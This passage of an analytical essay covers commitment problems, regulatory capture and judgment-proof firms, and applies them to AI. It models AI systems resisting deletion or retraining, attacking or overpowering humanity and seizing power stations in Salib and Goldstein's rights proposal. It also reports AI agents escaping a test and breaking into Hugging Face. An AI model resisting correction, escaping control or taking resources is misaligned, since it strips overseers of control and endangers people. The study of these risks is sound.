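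Powell's formulas show how much waste such a party will accept. The figures here are for a β of one half and a δ of 0.95, when A first takes office after B has passed up its own chance to insulate. If A expects to govern a fifth of the time, it will insulate its policy even if doing so wastes up to 61 percent of the policy's value. It will give up at most 31 percent if it expects to govern half the time, and only about a tenth if it expects to govern four-fifths of the time.

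Moe and others had argued that parties insulate their policies mainly when they are unsure who will govern next. In de Figueiredo's model, a party does so when it is fairly sure that it won't govern next. His study of the line-item veto, which lets a governor strike single items from a budget, supports the model. Fiscal conservatives proposed the veto significantly more often where they were politically weak than where they expected to keep control of the legislature. So an organization that expects to lose its position soon may be more tempted to entrench itself than one that feels secure.

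### An offer to AI systems

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, apply this kind of reasoning to conflict between people and AI systems that can carry out long-term plans and whose goals partly conflict with human ones. They call such a system low-power if people can reliably control it however much the goals conflict. Their example is GPT-4, which its owner could switch off at once. A high-power system could reliably overpower humanity and might need nothing from it. Moderate-power systems fall in between, with roughly human-level abilities, give or take a wide margin. These have some chance of escaping human control but would run a real risk in an open conflict. Salib and Goldstein think law can make a difference only to moderate-power systems.

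Under present law, an AI system is property. If its goals overlap with its owner's by 40 percent, the owner has good reason to replace it with one whose goals overlap by 80 percent. The system can't pursue its goals once deleted or retrained, so it has reason to resist, and the government would take the owner's side. Salib and Goldstein model this conflict as a prisoner's dilemma. Humans and AIs get 3,000 each if they leave each other alone and 1,000 each if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing.

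The obvious offer is a promise not to delete the system. Salib and Goldstein model this promise as a transfer of 1,500 from humans to AIs. An AI that obeys people who exploit it then gets 1,500, more than the 1,000 it would get from mutual attack, and the humans keep 3,500. This works only because a one-sided attack is worth 5,000 to humans before the transfer. The AI must receive more than 1,000 to obey, and humans must keep more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999, no transfer could meet both conditions. Humans could also withdraw the promise later, which is the same commitment problem that ruins the deals in Powell's examples.

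Salib and Goldstein therefore propose to give AI systems the right to make contracts, along with the property and tort rights that make contracts useful. A contract not to attack each other would be worthless, since the victims of a successful attack would have no court left to sue in. But a court can enforce small exchanges, such as a vaccine design in return for computing time. In the model, each exchange earns each side 3. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has earned more than the 5,000 it could have gained by attacking, and the trade can continue.

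The count of 1,667 depends on the odd assumption that a player who attacks gets 5,000 in total, as if its earlier trades had brought it nothing. In a smaller example in the article's appendix, each trade earns 4 and a one-sided attack earns 10. A player that trades twice and then attacks ends up with 10, although most people would count 18. A war might destroy some of the gains from trade, but an AI system that has already used its computing time for its own purposes keeps the results. If past gains are safe, the choice in every round depends only on whether future trades are worth more than 5,000.

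Salib and Goldstein ignore discounting and say that including it would generally just require more trades. But if the discount factor is below 0.9994 per trade, even an endless series of trades is worth less than 5,000. The two sides can stay above that threshold by trading often. With a discount factor of 0.95 per year, 86 trades a year would be enough, and Salib and Goldstein have billions in mind.

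The model's assumption of a fixed prize matters more. The winner of a conflict gets 5,000 once, while trade brings in more every year, so enough patience always favours peace. A victorious AI system would presumably keep using the computers and power stations it had seized. The prize would then be a lasting gain, as in the case of the supplier with two mills, and patience would no longer guarantee peace. Peace would depend on the system's chance of winning and on how much it earned each year from trade with people, compared with what it could earn from everything they owned.

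Even if trade is worth more than attack, the two sides may not trade. Each still does better by attacking if it expects the other to attack, so the game becomes a stag hunt. Suppose peaceful trade is worth 6,000 to each side in total. Either side should then trade only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same. If trade is worth 10,000, a one-in-six chance that the other will trade is enough. Salib and Goldstein argue that giving AI systems legal rights would help by showing them that people intend to trade. They would grant the rights early, while the systems are still weak, because a sacrifice that people could easily have avoided is more convincing than talk.

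Salib and Goldstein support the claim that trade restrains violence by citing a review in which about twice as many studies linked trade to peace as found the opposite. In a randomized experiment, Israelis given the chance to trade a portfolio of Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. This is decent evidence that commerce can make people less willing to fight one another, but it is weaker evidence about a trading partner that can copy itself and may soon be much stronger.

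### When AI power rises quickly

Salib and Goldstein recognize the danger of preventive war, which they call the Thucydides Trap. They say this danger undermines promises not to delete AI systems, but that rights to trade avoid it because trade makes both sides richer. Powell's condition gives a way to check this claim.

Let humans be the declining side and AI systems the rising one, with the same numbers as before. Suppose that trade adds t to each period's total and that a war would end it. The condition becomes

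δΔ > (1 − δ)p + d + δr + t,

so the gains from trade count as an extra cost of fighting. If trade adds 20 percent to the total, the shift needed to provoke a war rises from about 0.107 to 0.311 per period. If it adds more than about 58 percent, no shift is large enough, because an AI system's chance of winning can't rise above 1. Trade can therefore do much of what Salib and Goldstein claim for it, even when power is shifting fast.

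But this assumes that the trade continues. Salib and Goldstein say that a high-power system would risk almost nothing in a conflict and might have no use for human labour. Suppose a moderate-power system is about to become a high-power one. Trade then adds 20 percent for one last period and nothing afterwards, and r falls to zero. Humans gain from attacking first if the shift exceeds about 0.061, a lower threshold than without any trade. The system's chance of winning would rise from 30 percent to near certainty, a shift more than ten times as large as that threshold.

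If both sides know when this will happen, they face a last period, which unravels cooperation in an ordinary repeated game. Salib and Goldstein note that their result requires a game with no fixed number of rounds. Cooperation would be easier to sustain if the two sides didn't know the date, or if people disagreed about what was coming. The model leaves out such disagreement because it treats humanity as one actor.

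Salib and Goldstein would deny AI systems any right to improve themselves, because people would not keep their promises to AI systems they expected to become far more powerful. Salib and Goldstein would also forbid AI systems to improve their own abilities without human oversight or to invest in weapons and political influence. The penalty would depend on how much closer a violation brought the system to ungovernable power, even if it had not yet harmed anyone. In Powell's terms, such duties keep Δ small. Salib and Goldstein suggest raising r as well, for example with an emergency mechanism that would cripple the world's production of advanced AI chips if an AI system attacked. This mechanism could deter an attack even if it would not save humanity, as long as losing the chips would harm AI systems more than people.

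### Objections and replies

Salib and Goldstein answer the most basic objection to their proposal, which is that capable AI systems won't need anything people can sell. They reply with comparative advantage. A tax lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she does better to pay an accountant $300 for it. Similarly, an AI system that is short of chips might pay people to maintain its servers even if it could do the work better itself, because doing so would use up chips. They concede that the argument fails if the system is short of something people also need. If it is short of energy, for example, it does better to take the power stations and let people go without. Their reply therefore depends on which resource runs short, which nobody can yet predict.

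Another worry is that the rights would make AI systems rich and therefore dangerous. Salib and Goldstein answer that a moderate-power system without rights would attack anyway, so in the worst case the rights only delay the conflict. They admit that the delay could harm people if the system used its wealth to become high-power in the meantime, because people might have won the earlier conflict and would certainly lose the later one. The reply also assumes that humans and AIs begin in a prisoner's dilemma. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that their relations might instead resemble a stag hunt from the start. Peace would then be possible without the rights, and granting them could create a new danger.

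Critics might also fear that people could never take back AI systems' legal rights. Salib and Goldstein think they could. If AI systems did something frightening, such as trying and failing to seize power, people would unite against them, and the rights would probably not prevent this. This answers the worry but weakens the case for the rights as a commitment. The prospect of future trade restrains an AI system only if it expects people to honour its contracts, and it has less reason to expect this if a scare caused by another system could lead people to take its rights away.

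## Capturing the regulator to remove later punishment

Once the supplier owns both mills, the customer can't punish it by buying elsewhere, but a regulator can still punish it by capping the price of steel or fining it for shipping a lower grade than it promised. The supplier therefore has a reason to win the regulator over. *Regulatory capture* occurs when a regulator consistently serves the firms it regulates in ways that harm the public. Capture may earn a firm nothing by itself, but it reduces the punishment the firm faces for other breaches later.

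### What capture is worth to a firm

If a supplier's other customers never hear about the bad steel, its punishment payoff is 9 instead of 4. This cuts its future loss from 114 to 19, so a gain of 30 becomes worth taking. A firm that captures its regulator can deliberately put itself in the same position, if a breach then brings only a token fine and a few lost customers.

The value of capture depends on g, the firm's gain from the breach. If g is below 19, even the mild punishment deters the breach, and capture adds nothing. If g is between 19 and 114, capture makes an unprofitable breach profitable and is worth g − 19. Above 114, the firm would have cheated anyway, and capture saves it 95 in punishment. Capture is therefore worth 11 to a firm that could gain 30 and 81 to a firm that could gain 100. If an attempt costs 5 and may fail, the first firm needs a success probability of about 0.45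 to make it worthwhile, while the second needs only 0.06. Larger gains should therefore lead to more attempts at capture, even if regulators are no easier to capture.

These figures assume that capture lasts forever. Suppose instead that it survives each period with probability q, and that a reformed regulator then punishes the old breach in full. The firm loses 1 per period while capture lasts and 6 afterwards, so its future loss is

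114 − 5δq/(1 − δq).

At q = 0.98, capture lasts 50 periods on average, and the loss is about 47, which exceeds the gain of 30. The gain exceeds the loss only if capture lasts more than about 150 periods on average. But if the reformed regulator doesn't reopen old cases and the firm goes back to earning 10, the loss is only δq/(1 − δq), or 13.5 at q = 0.98. This is less than the gain, so at this value of q the prospect of reform deters the firm only if the reformed regulator can reopen old cases.

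### How firms win influence

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), Stigler argued that an industry usually acquires its regulation and benefits from it, with exceptions such as heavy taxes on whiskey. He attacked the view that governments regulate industries mainly to protect the public.

George Stigler noticed that industries seldom ask the government for cash. Import quotas on oil cost American consumers about $5 billion a year, though by his figures $2.5 billion in cash would have pleased the refiners as much. Cash would attract new firms that claim a share of it, so industries prefer quotas and licences, which keep new firms out. When he wrote, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not allowed a single new trunk line since its creation in 1938. Control of entry also weakens reputation as a restraint, because customers who lose trust in a firm have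 nowhere else to go.

Voters would presumably reject an oil quota in a referendum, but nobody holds a referendum on each quota. Each voter loses too little from a quota to study it, while the industry gains enough to reward a political party with votes and campaign money. Together, the public loses more than the industry gains, as in Powell's examples of wasteful conflict, but it is too scattered to offer the industry a better deal.

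Zingales (2017), in *Towards a Political Theory of the Firm*, describes a "Medici vicious circle", named after the family that ruled Florence, in which money buys political power and political power makes more money. The East India Company got a 15-year charter in 1600. When Parliament licensed a rival, some of the company's stockholders bought into the rival and forced a merger. The company then lent the Treasury £3.2 million in return for a renewed monopoly, and it lobbied and bribed for further extensions until 1833.

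Campaign money and lobbying are the most visible ways for companies to influence regulators, but the sums are surprisingly small. Google spent $16 million on lobbying in 2014, about 0.02 percent of its revenue. Zingales suggests that companies needn't spend much because the public is so badly organized. He also suggests that officials give way in advance, for fear that business will shut them out after they leave office, and he takes the rarity of such ostracism as proof that the threat works. The threat may work, but ostracism would also be rare if there were no threat.

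A firm can offer an official a future job instead of a bribe, provided the official expects the firm to survive long enough to keep its promise. Zingales notes that at the peak of the financial crisis, an offer from JP Morgan was worth more than one from Citigroup, which might not have survived. A secure firm can therefore make credible promises that a struggling rival can't, which eases the commitment problem that made deals fail in Powell's models.

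His example is Citicorp's 1998 merger with Travelers, an insurance company. The law then forbade such mergers. Robert Rubin, the Treasury Secretary, worked to change the law and left office the day after the House passed its version of the bill. Three months later he joined Citigroup at $15 million a year, with no operating duties. The timing looks bad, but we can't tell from it whether anyone had promised him the job, and the bill had wide support in the House, which passed it by 343 votes to 86.

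A firm can also influence a regulator less visibly, by controlling information. *Regulatory Capture* (Dal Bó, 2006) reviews three-level models in which a government relies on an agency to learn what a firm knows about itself. If the firm profits from the government's ignorance, it can reward the agency for keeping quiet. Sometimes a firm can keep information from the government without the agency's help. Zingales reports that DuPont hid information and invoked trade secrets, delaying by more than 30 years its liability for contaminating the water near its West Virginia factory. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes a similar danger in technology policy, where lawmakers who know that they lack expertise turn to dominant companies that have a stake in the answer.

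Finally, firms can help write rules or block them. After the financial crisis, Congress told the Securities and Exchange Commission to let large investors nominate company directors. The Business Roundtable, a lobby group, sued, and a court threw out the rule because the commission had not weighed the rule's costs against its benefits. Zingales offered to do that analysis for free, but the commission's chair told him it had other priorities. The commission had fought the industry in court, so it was hardly under the industry's control, but it may have helped the industry unintentionally by giving up on a rule it could have repaired.

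### What the evidence supports

Stigler tested his theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking short-haul freight from the railways. He expected stricter limits where railway hauls were short, since trucks competed hardest there, and looser limits where farmers owned many trucks. He found both patterns. Together with road quality, these factors accounted for about half of the variation in limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. Texas and Louisiana let trucks carry 14,000 pounds if they served only one railway station, but only 7,000 if they served two or more and so competed with the trains.

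But states with better roads also allowed heavier trucks, as a government would if it simply wanted to protect its roads. Stigler called the results of his other test, on when states began to license various occupations, "not robust".

*Seize the State, Seize the Day* (Hellman, Jones and Kaufmann, 2000) uses a 1999 survey of firms in 22 formerly communist countries to measure capture. Interviewers met managers or owners face to face, usually at 125 to 150 firms per country (Hellman and Kaufmann, *Confronting the Challenge of State Capture in Transition Economies*). They asked whether the firm had paid officials to influence laws or regulations, and how much the sale of parliamentary votes, decrees and court rulings affected its business. From these answers, Hellman and colleagues sorted the countries into eleven with high capture and eleven with low.

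Firms that had paid grew faster than comparable firms that hadn't in the high-capture countries, but did worse in the low-capture countries. The business sector as a whole grew about ten percentage points less over three years in the high-capture countries, so the firms that had paid gained at a heavy cost to everyone else.

This is one survey at one time, so it can't establish causation. Firms that are growing anyway have more money for bribes, and weak courts could produce both slow growth and officials who take bribes. Still, the contrast between the two groups of countries suggests that buying laws helps firms only where officials already run a market in them. Not all the buyers wanted privileges. New firms with insecure property rights were almost twice as likely to pay as those with secure ones, and many seem to have been buying protection that the state should have given them for free.

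Zingales cites two results for the United States. Lambert found in 2015 that regulators were 44.7 percent less likely to start enforcement actions against banks that lobbied. Brown and Huang found in 2017 that companies' shares rose an extra 1 percent in the two months after their executives visited the White House. Lambert's result is close to the evidence needed to test the restraint condition, because it concerns the chance of punishment. But influence may not explain either result, since banks that lobby may also have better lawyers and break fewer rules, and executives may get their meetings when good news is already on the way.

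*Revolving Door Lobbyists*, by Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012), comes closer to isolating a cause. When a US senator left office, lobbyists who had once worked for that senator brought in 24 percent less revenue. The lobbyists' skills presumably hadn't changed overnight, so clients must have been paying partly for the connection. The drop in revenue doesn't show whether the connection changed any law.

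This is far from showing that industries generally control their regulators. In their conclusion to *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Moss and Carpenter write that compelling evidence no longer supports the older, more extreme diagnoses, and that capture is a matter of degree. Wallach, in a review of the book, reports their complaint that most people who allege capture never try rigorously to establish a cause. Moss and Carpenter's definition requires regulation to serve the industry "consistently or repeatedly", so one decision in the industry's favor isn't enough. Dal Bó's definition, as quoted in *Law Proofing the Future*, covers any process through which special interests affect state intervention, which would include nearly all lobbying.

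Zingales's account of Google has the weakness that Moss and Carpenter criticize. Staff at the Federal Trade Commission concluded that Google had unlawfully maintained its monopoly in search, but the commissioners unanimously dropped the case. Zingales wonders whether 427 White House visits by employees of Google and associated firms played a part. But that count runs to October 2015, more than two years after the commission closed the case. Commissioners can also disagree with their staff for honest reasons.

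Capture can also end. According to Zingales, big business dominated American politics in the late nineteenth century, and four decades of reform curbed its power, starting with a 1907 ban on corporate contributions to federal candidates. Such reform helps the public, but the prospect of it deters only weakly, because at a discount factor of δ = 0.95 per year, a loss 40 years away counts for only about 13 percent as much as the same loss today.

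### What AI companies spend

Wei and colleagues published an interview study of regulatory capture in AI policy in 2024, when AI developers still spent little on lobbying in Washington. Anthropic first registered to lobby in 2023 and spent at least $50,000 in the third quarter of that year (Axios, *Tech lobbying watch*, 2023). In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.11 million, OpenAI $1.53 million and the chipmaker Nvidia $2.15 million, all company records (Infobae, *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington*, 2026). Google regularly spends more than $3 million a quarter (UA.News, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records*, 2026).

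Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) rightly warns that lobbying figures don't show whether a company changed any decision or which side of a bill it took. The companies have not always got their way. Fakti's *AI firms spend record amounts on lobbying in US* (2026) notes that they failed to persuade Congress to bar state AI laws, and that the government used export controls to stop the spread of Anthropic's Fable model over cybersecurity concerns. The Federal Trade Commission has also demanded information from Anthropic and OpenAI about safety incidents, according to Infobae.

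Far more money has gone into elections through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums independently of candidates. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports that Leading the Future raised $125 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. The group wants one federal framework instead of state laws. Public First Action, which backs candidates who favour stricter oversight, raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic.

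NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports the results of the November 2026 midterms. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won, with two races still uncalled. Public First says it spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 candidates won. The win rates mean little, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats.

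Leading the Future's best-known success was the defeat of Alex Bores, the architect of New York's AI law, in a congressional primary. It spent $8 million against him, but Public First spent $15 million supporting him, so money alone can't explain the result. In South Carolina, Leading the Future spent more than $4.1 million supporting a Republican senator who lost a seat her party normally holds. The Straits Times' *US midterms* suggests that heavy spending may have motivated the other side in some races.

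Some of the effect might not show up in results. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* quotes Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, who thinks the aim was to frighten lawmakers away from AI safety altogether. If so, the effect would be that lawmakers didn't introduce some bills. One could look for it by checking whether the bills lawmakers sponsored changed more after the threat among those in vulnerable seats than among those in safe ones.

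*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies would also try to influence a central AI regulator, since AI threatens their incomes. Their lobbying would make it harder for AI developers to capture the regulator, though another group still could.

### When companies ask for rules

In March 2025, OpenAI proposed regulatory relief in return for cooperation with the government, according to Exame. By September 2026, it was calling for mandatory safety rules instead (Reuters, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*).

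A charitable explanation is that the company had changed its mind after its agents escaped from a test in July and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A company that wants to be careful also has reason to prefer rules that bind its competitors, because otherwise it loses business by being careful.

*Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022) explains that Sam Peltzman, an economist who revised Stigler's theory of regulation, observed that even useful safety rules can favour large firms. Established drug companies bear the cost of proving a medicine safe more easily than small innovators do, and the banking rules of 2010 drove out many smaller banks. A national AI law could also favour large firms, and could replace stricter state laws. However, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* says that technology companies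 have seldom lobbied for rules that keep competitors out, and have more often exploited existing rules.

The same company could have both motives, and outsiders can't measure how much each contributes. They can instead ask whether a given rule raises or lowers what a company loses after a breach.

California's SB 813 and AB 1405, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 9, 2026, could do either. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that the laws create a register of AI auditors and a higher tier of state-credentialed "independent verification organizations". Auditors may not review their own earlier work, or take on an audit if a financial interest would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. They also may not assign anyone who was materially responsible for the same subject at the audited company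 in the past 12 months. These provisions directly address the jobs channel.

The laws don't require any company to have an audit, but an audit can reduce a company's legal liability. In the restraint condition, lower liability raises p, as capture does. A company with a strict auditor earns this protection by making breaches less likely, but one with a lenient auditor can legally reduce its later punishment without earning the reduction.

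Newsom seems to regard the laws as a start. On September 18 he ordered state officials to speed them up and asked experts to consider stronger duties, including auditors inside AI companies and an emergency shutoff for the most advanced models (Random Lengths News, *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”*, 2026).

The voluntary White House accord of September 29 relies much more on reputation. Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, xAI, Google and Meta promised internal controls, board supervision and outside audits, and President Trump called the accord "morally binding". A company that breaks its promise risks public anger and perhaps the loss of some customers, but the accord adds no fine. The lack of a fine does no harm as long as the accord supplements binding law. If Congress treated the accord as a reason not to legislate, or to cancel state penalties, p would rise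 for all six companies at once.

### Telling capture from influence

Companies regularly influence regulators, often by supplying evidence that improves a rule. A stronger sign of capture would be an agency that, year after year, punished well-connected firms less severely than others for similar violations, which would be hard to explain as honest persuasion. The evidence would be stronger still if a firm began to receive ordinary penalties after losing its connections for an unrelated reason, as the lobbyists lost theirs when their senators left. It is also suspicious when an agency rejects its staff's findings or a firm hires an official who closed a case against it, but each can have an innocent explanation.

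By that standard, the record of AI companies up to November 2026 looks like influence rather than capture. The companies have bought a lot of access, but governments have still investigated them, blocked a product and passed laws they must obey. But there have been too few enforcement cases to rule out capture yet. Better evidence will come from how the Federal Trade Commission concludes its inquiries, whether California's auditors ever publish a damning report on a company that pays them, and what penalties a national law would create to replace any state penalties it removes.

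## When the gain exceeds any penalty that can be collected

Even a regulator that no company has captured may fail to deter a breach, because it can't take more from an offender than the offender has. The steel supplier owns a factory, some stock and a bank balance. If a breach is worth more than all of these together, raising the fine can't make it unprofitable.

### Becker's rule

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, assumed that people commit an offence when they expect more from it than from any other use of their time and resources. So to deter someone who judges gambles by their average payoff, the penalty times the chance of punishment must exceed the gain. If the supplier can gain 30 from a shipment of bad steel and faces an even chance of punishment, the penalty must exceed 60. If the authorities punish only one offender in ten, it must exceed 300.

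Raising a fine costs a government less than catching more offenders, which seems to favour huge fines and few inspectors. In *A Note on Optimal Fines When Wealth Varies Among Individuals*, Polinsky and Shavell (1991) start from the result that, under certain conditions, the best fine takes an offender's entire wealth. They show that when people's wealth varies, the best fine is generally less than the wealth of the richest.

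Punishing every offence with ruin has other drawbacks. Becker warned that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when punishments are severe. He also cited studies in which the number of offences usually depended more on the chance of conviction than on the severity of the sentence. Moreover, an offender who already faces the maximum punishment has no reason to avoid a worse offence. Polinsky and Shavell (2008) point out in *law, public enforcement of* that a kidnapper may go on to kill the victim unless killing brings a heavier punishment. Similarly, a supplier that expects to lose everything over bad steel can bribe the inspector at no extra risk. A legislature that wants to deter the worst breaches therefore has to reserve its heaviest punishments for them.

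### Owners who can't pay for accidents

An organization is *judgment-proof* if it can't pay in full the penalties or damages a court could impose. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of an electric utility with assets of $100 million deciding whether to build a nuclear plant. An accident could cause billions in losses, but the utility can lose only its $100 million. It may therefore build a plant that it shouldn't, and then spend too little on safety.

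Suppose a factory has a 10 percent chance of an accident that would cause 100 in damage, and precautions costing 3 would cut the chance to 5 percent. An owner who can pay for all the damage loses 10 on average without the precautions and 3 + 5 = 8 with them, so the owner takes them. An owner with assets of only 40 loses 4 on average without the precautions and 3 + 2 = 5 with them, so the owner skips them. The precautions prevent as much harm in the second case, but most of the benefit goes to other people. Only an owner with assets above 60 has reason to pay for them.

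This example assumes strict liability, under which the owner pays for any accident, however careful the owner was. Under a negligence rule, an owner that takes proper care owes nothing. The owner with assets of 40 then loses 3 with the precautions and 4 without them, so it takes the precautions, as would any owner with assets above 30. Shavell likewise finds that the problem is less severe under negligence. But careful owners don't pay for the accidents that still happen, so they may run the factory even when it does more harm than good.

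Owners with few assets can also be too careful. Miceli and Segerson (2002), in *A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers*, build on a 1990 paper by Beard, who noticed that victims can't claim money the owner has already spent on precautions. This makes precautions slightly cheaper for an owner that might go bankrupt, so it may buy too many. The effect is small when accidents are rare. In the factory example, precautions become worth buying for the owner once its assets reach 57, rather than 60.

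### A deliberate breach

Suppose the supplier can gain 200 from a deliberate breach, its other assets are worth 50 and the chance of punishment is one half. Under Becker's rule, the penalty must exceed 400. If a court can seize only the other assets, the expected penalty is 25. If it can also recover the gain, the maximum penalty is 250 and the expected penalty is 125. The breach is profitable in both cases. Even with full recovery, the court can deter it only if the chance of punishment is more than 80 percent, since 0.8 × 250 = 200.

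If a court can take back the gain g and also seize the violator's other assets A, the chance of punishment needed to deter the breach is g/(g + A). When A is 50, that chance is 95 percent for a gain of 1,000 and 99.5 percent for a gain of 10,000. If the court can't recover the gain, even certain punishment fails to deter the breach once g exceeds A.

So much depends on whether a court can undo the gain. It can order the supplier to pay back money or sell the second mill. Secret knowledge is harder to take away. A company that steals a rival's process can return the documents, but its engineers still know the process, and an order not to use it is hard to enforce inside a closed factory. Power is even harder to take away, because whoever holds it may decide whether anyone tries.

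An actor that has entrenched itself faces no penalty, so penalties fall only on failed attempts. In the example of permanent entrenchment, at a discount factor of δ = 0.95, keeping faith was worth 200, success 600 and failure 80. If the actor has another 50 in assets, and a court takes everything after a failed attempt, including all future earnings, the attempt is still worth more than keeping faith on average when its success probability exceeds 250/650, or about 0.38. Without the extra 50, the threshold is one third.

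### Arranging to be unable to pay

An organization can also deliberately arrange to have few assets that a court can reach. Che and Spier (2008), in *Strategic Judgment Proofing*, describe how New York taxi owners did this in the 1990s, when taxi and livery accidents in the city rose by 41 percent. Most of the 12,000 cabs carried minimal insurance. An owner's most valuable asset was the medallion, a licence worth about $275,000, but owners borrowed so heavily against their medallions that little remained for victims. Owners of large fleets also split them into many companies with two or three medallions each.

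Other businesses and wealthy people have also taken steps to protect their assets, as taxi owners did. After an oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, the French company Elf Aquitaine stopped retaining ownership of its oil during shipment to American refineries. In a 2003 survey of people with more than $1 million, 35 percent had a plan to protect their assets, up from 17 percent in 2000.

Che and Spier show that the obvious reform, paying victims before lenders, can make owners less careful. In their example, an owner borrows $300 for a medallion, which will bring in a further $200. An accident would do $1,000 of harm, and an effort that costs the owner $18 would cut the chance of one from 20 to 10 percent. If the lender has first claim on the medallion, it runs no risk and charges no interest. The owner then has the full $200 to lose and makes the effort, which saves the owner $20 on average.

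If victims have first claim, the lender charges about 11 percent to cover its risk. The owner then has only $167 to lose, and saving a tenth of that, about $17, doesn't justify spending $18. If the lender also has to pay for whatever harm the owner can't, it charges 30 percent, and the owner has only $111 to lose.

An owner that can give lenders first claim will borrow more than the $300 it needs for the medallion. It can borrow another $200 against its earnings and spend or hide the money, which leaves it with nothing to lose and no reason to take care. Che and Spier would therefore give lenders first claim only for that $300 and put victims ahead of any further loan.

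### Evidence from oil wells and factories

Oil and gas drilling illustrates the judgment-proof problem. As The Hamilton Project (2023) notes, a gas well earns revenue immediately, while the damage may not become clear until the producer has disappeared or run out of money. Drillers often set aside far too little money in advance. Using data for 2022, the advocacy group Public Citizen compared bonds of $2,122 per well on US federal land with a low estimate of $35,000 for cleaning up a well. The bonds would have covered about 6 percent of that cost.

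In 2001, Texas began to require drillers to insure against damage that they couldn't pay for themselves. In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, Boomhower (2019) used this change to measure how much bankruptcy protection had mattered. Small firms' environmental records improved substantially, and their production fell. Most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better records. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), large drillers violated water protection rules about as often as before, while small drillers committed noticeably fewer violations. Some of the decline occurred because the worst offenders left.

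The theory predicts this, because the large firms already had enough to lose. The comparison also makes it unlikely that a general change in Texas, such as stricter inspection of all drillers, explains the result.

An oil or gas well that has stopped producing needs plugging, which typically costs between $20,000 and $180,000. A rich company can avoid the bill by selling the well to a small one that may later go bankrupt. To see whether companies do this deliberately, Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman followed hundreds of thousands of wells in four states from 1992 to 2023 in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*. Sold wells that had stopped producing were 5 percentage points less likely to be plugged five years later than wells that hadn't changed hands, according to NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026). Low-value wells changed hands most often, usually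 passing to a smaller firm.

Small firms can also have honest reasons to buy old wells. Their running costs may be lower, and wells sold to them were more likely to remain in production. But sold wells produced about as much oil in total as other wells, so the sales didn't generally bring extra oil to offset the unplugged wells.

Parent companies respond to liability too. A 1998 Supreme Court decision made it harder to hold some parent companies liable for their subsidiaries' environmental clean-ups. In a 2021 study of American factories, Akey and Appel found that the affected subsidiaries then increased their toxic emissions by 5 to 9 percent. The increase seems to have come from lower investment in pollution control, not higher production.

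All of this evidence concerns pollution and neglected maintenance, where the firm saves some money and hopes that nothing goes wrong. It shows that firms respond to how much they can lose, but not how they would respond to a chance at lasting power, which few firms in these studies could have had.

### Making the offender able to pay

A government can require anyone who runs a dangerous business to have a minimum amount of assets. In the factory example, a minimum of just over 60 would lead every owner to take precautions, even though an accident does 100 of harm. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that the best minimum is always below the possible harm. A higher minimum would shut out too many people who aren't rich but whose businesses do more good than harm.

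Compulsory insurance lets poorer owners stay in business. Suppose the factory owner with assets of 40 must buy cover for the full 100. If the insurer can see whether the owner takes precautions, it charges a premium of 5 with them and 10 without. Precautions cost 3, so the owner takes them and pays 8 in total instead of 10. If the insurer can't see them, the premium is the same either way and the owner saves nothing by being careful. Shavell concludes that compulsory insurance is better than a minimum-asset rule when insurers can observe care, and may be worse when they can't.

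Insurance is less useful against a deliberate breach. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce contracts that insure people against the consequences of their own wrongdoing. If they did enforce them, the insurer would pay for the breach while the offender kept the gain. Requiring minimum assets does help, but the required amount grows with the gain. With a 50% chance of punishment, the breach worth 200 is deterred only if the offender has other assets of at least 200 when a court can recover the gain, or 400 when it can't.

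A court can collect more by making a company's owners pay its debts. Shavell expects this to reduce risk if the owners have assets of their own and can control what the company does. Che and Spier agree about an entrepreneur who runs the business, but not about outside shareholders who can't influence it. Those shareholders would demand a larger share of the company to cover the risk of paying its debts, leaving the entrepreneur with less to lose.

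Losing a licence can deprive a supplier of future earnings that no court could collect. If the supplier expects to earn 10 a year from next year on, those earnings are worth 190 at δ = 0.95. If a court would recover the gain of 200, seize the other 50 and close the supplier for good, an even chance of punishment makes the expected loss 220, which is enough to deter the breach. If the court can't recover the gain, the expected loss is only 120. The threat of closure also has to be believable. The same people mustn't be able to reopen under another name, and a government may hesitate to close the only steel mill in the region.

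Polinsky and Shavell recommend prison only after fines have exhausted an offender's wealth, because it costs society far more than a fine. But prison can be effective against organizations, because the people who carry out a breach rarely receive all of the gain. Suppose that a manager would get 20 of the supplier's gain of 200. If the chance of punishment is even, a prison sentence that she would pay more than 40 to avoid would deter her. Deterring the supplier itself at the same odds would take a fine of more than 400.

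### Who remains to be punished when AI systems decide

In an AI-run organization, an AI system may both decide on a breach and carry it out, so no employee has to risk prison for a small share of the proceeds. This removes one of the easiest deterrents to apply, even if the system is no more dishonest than the manager it replaced.

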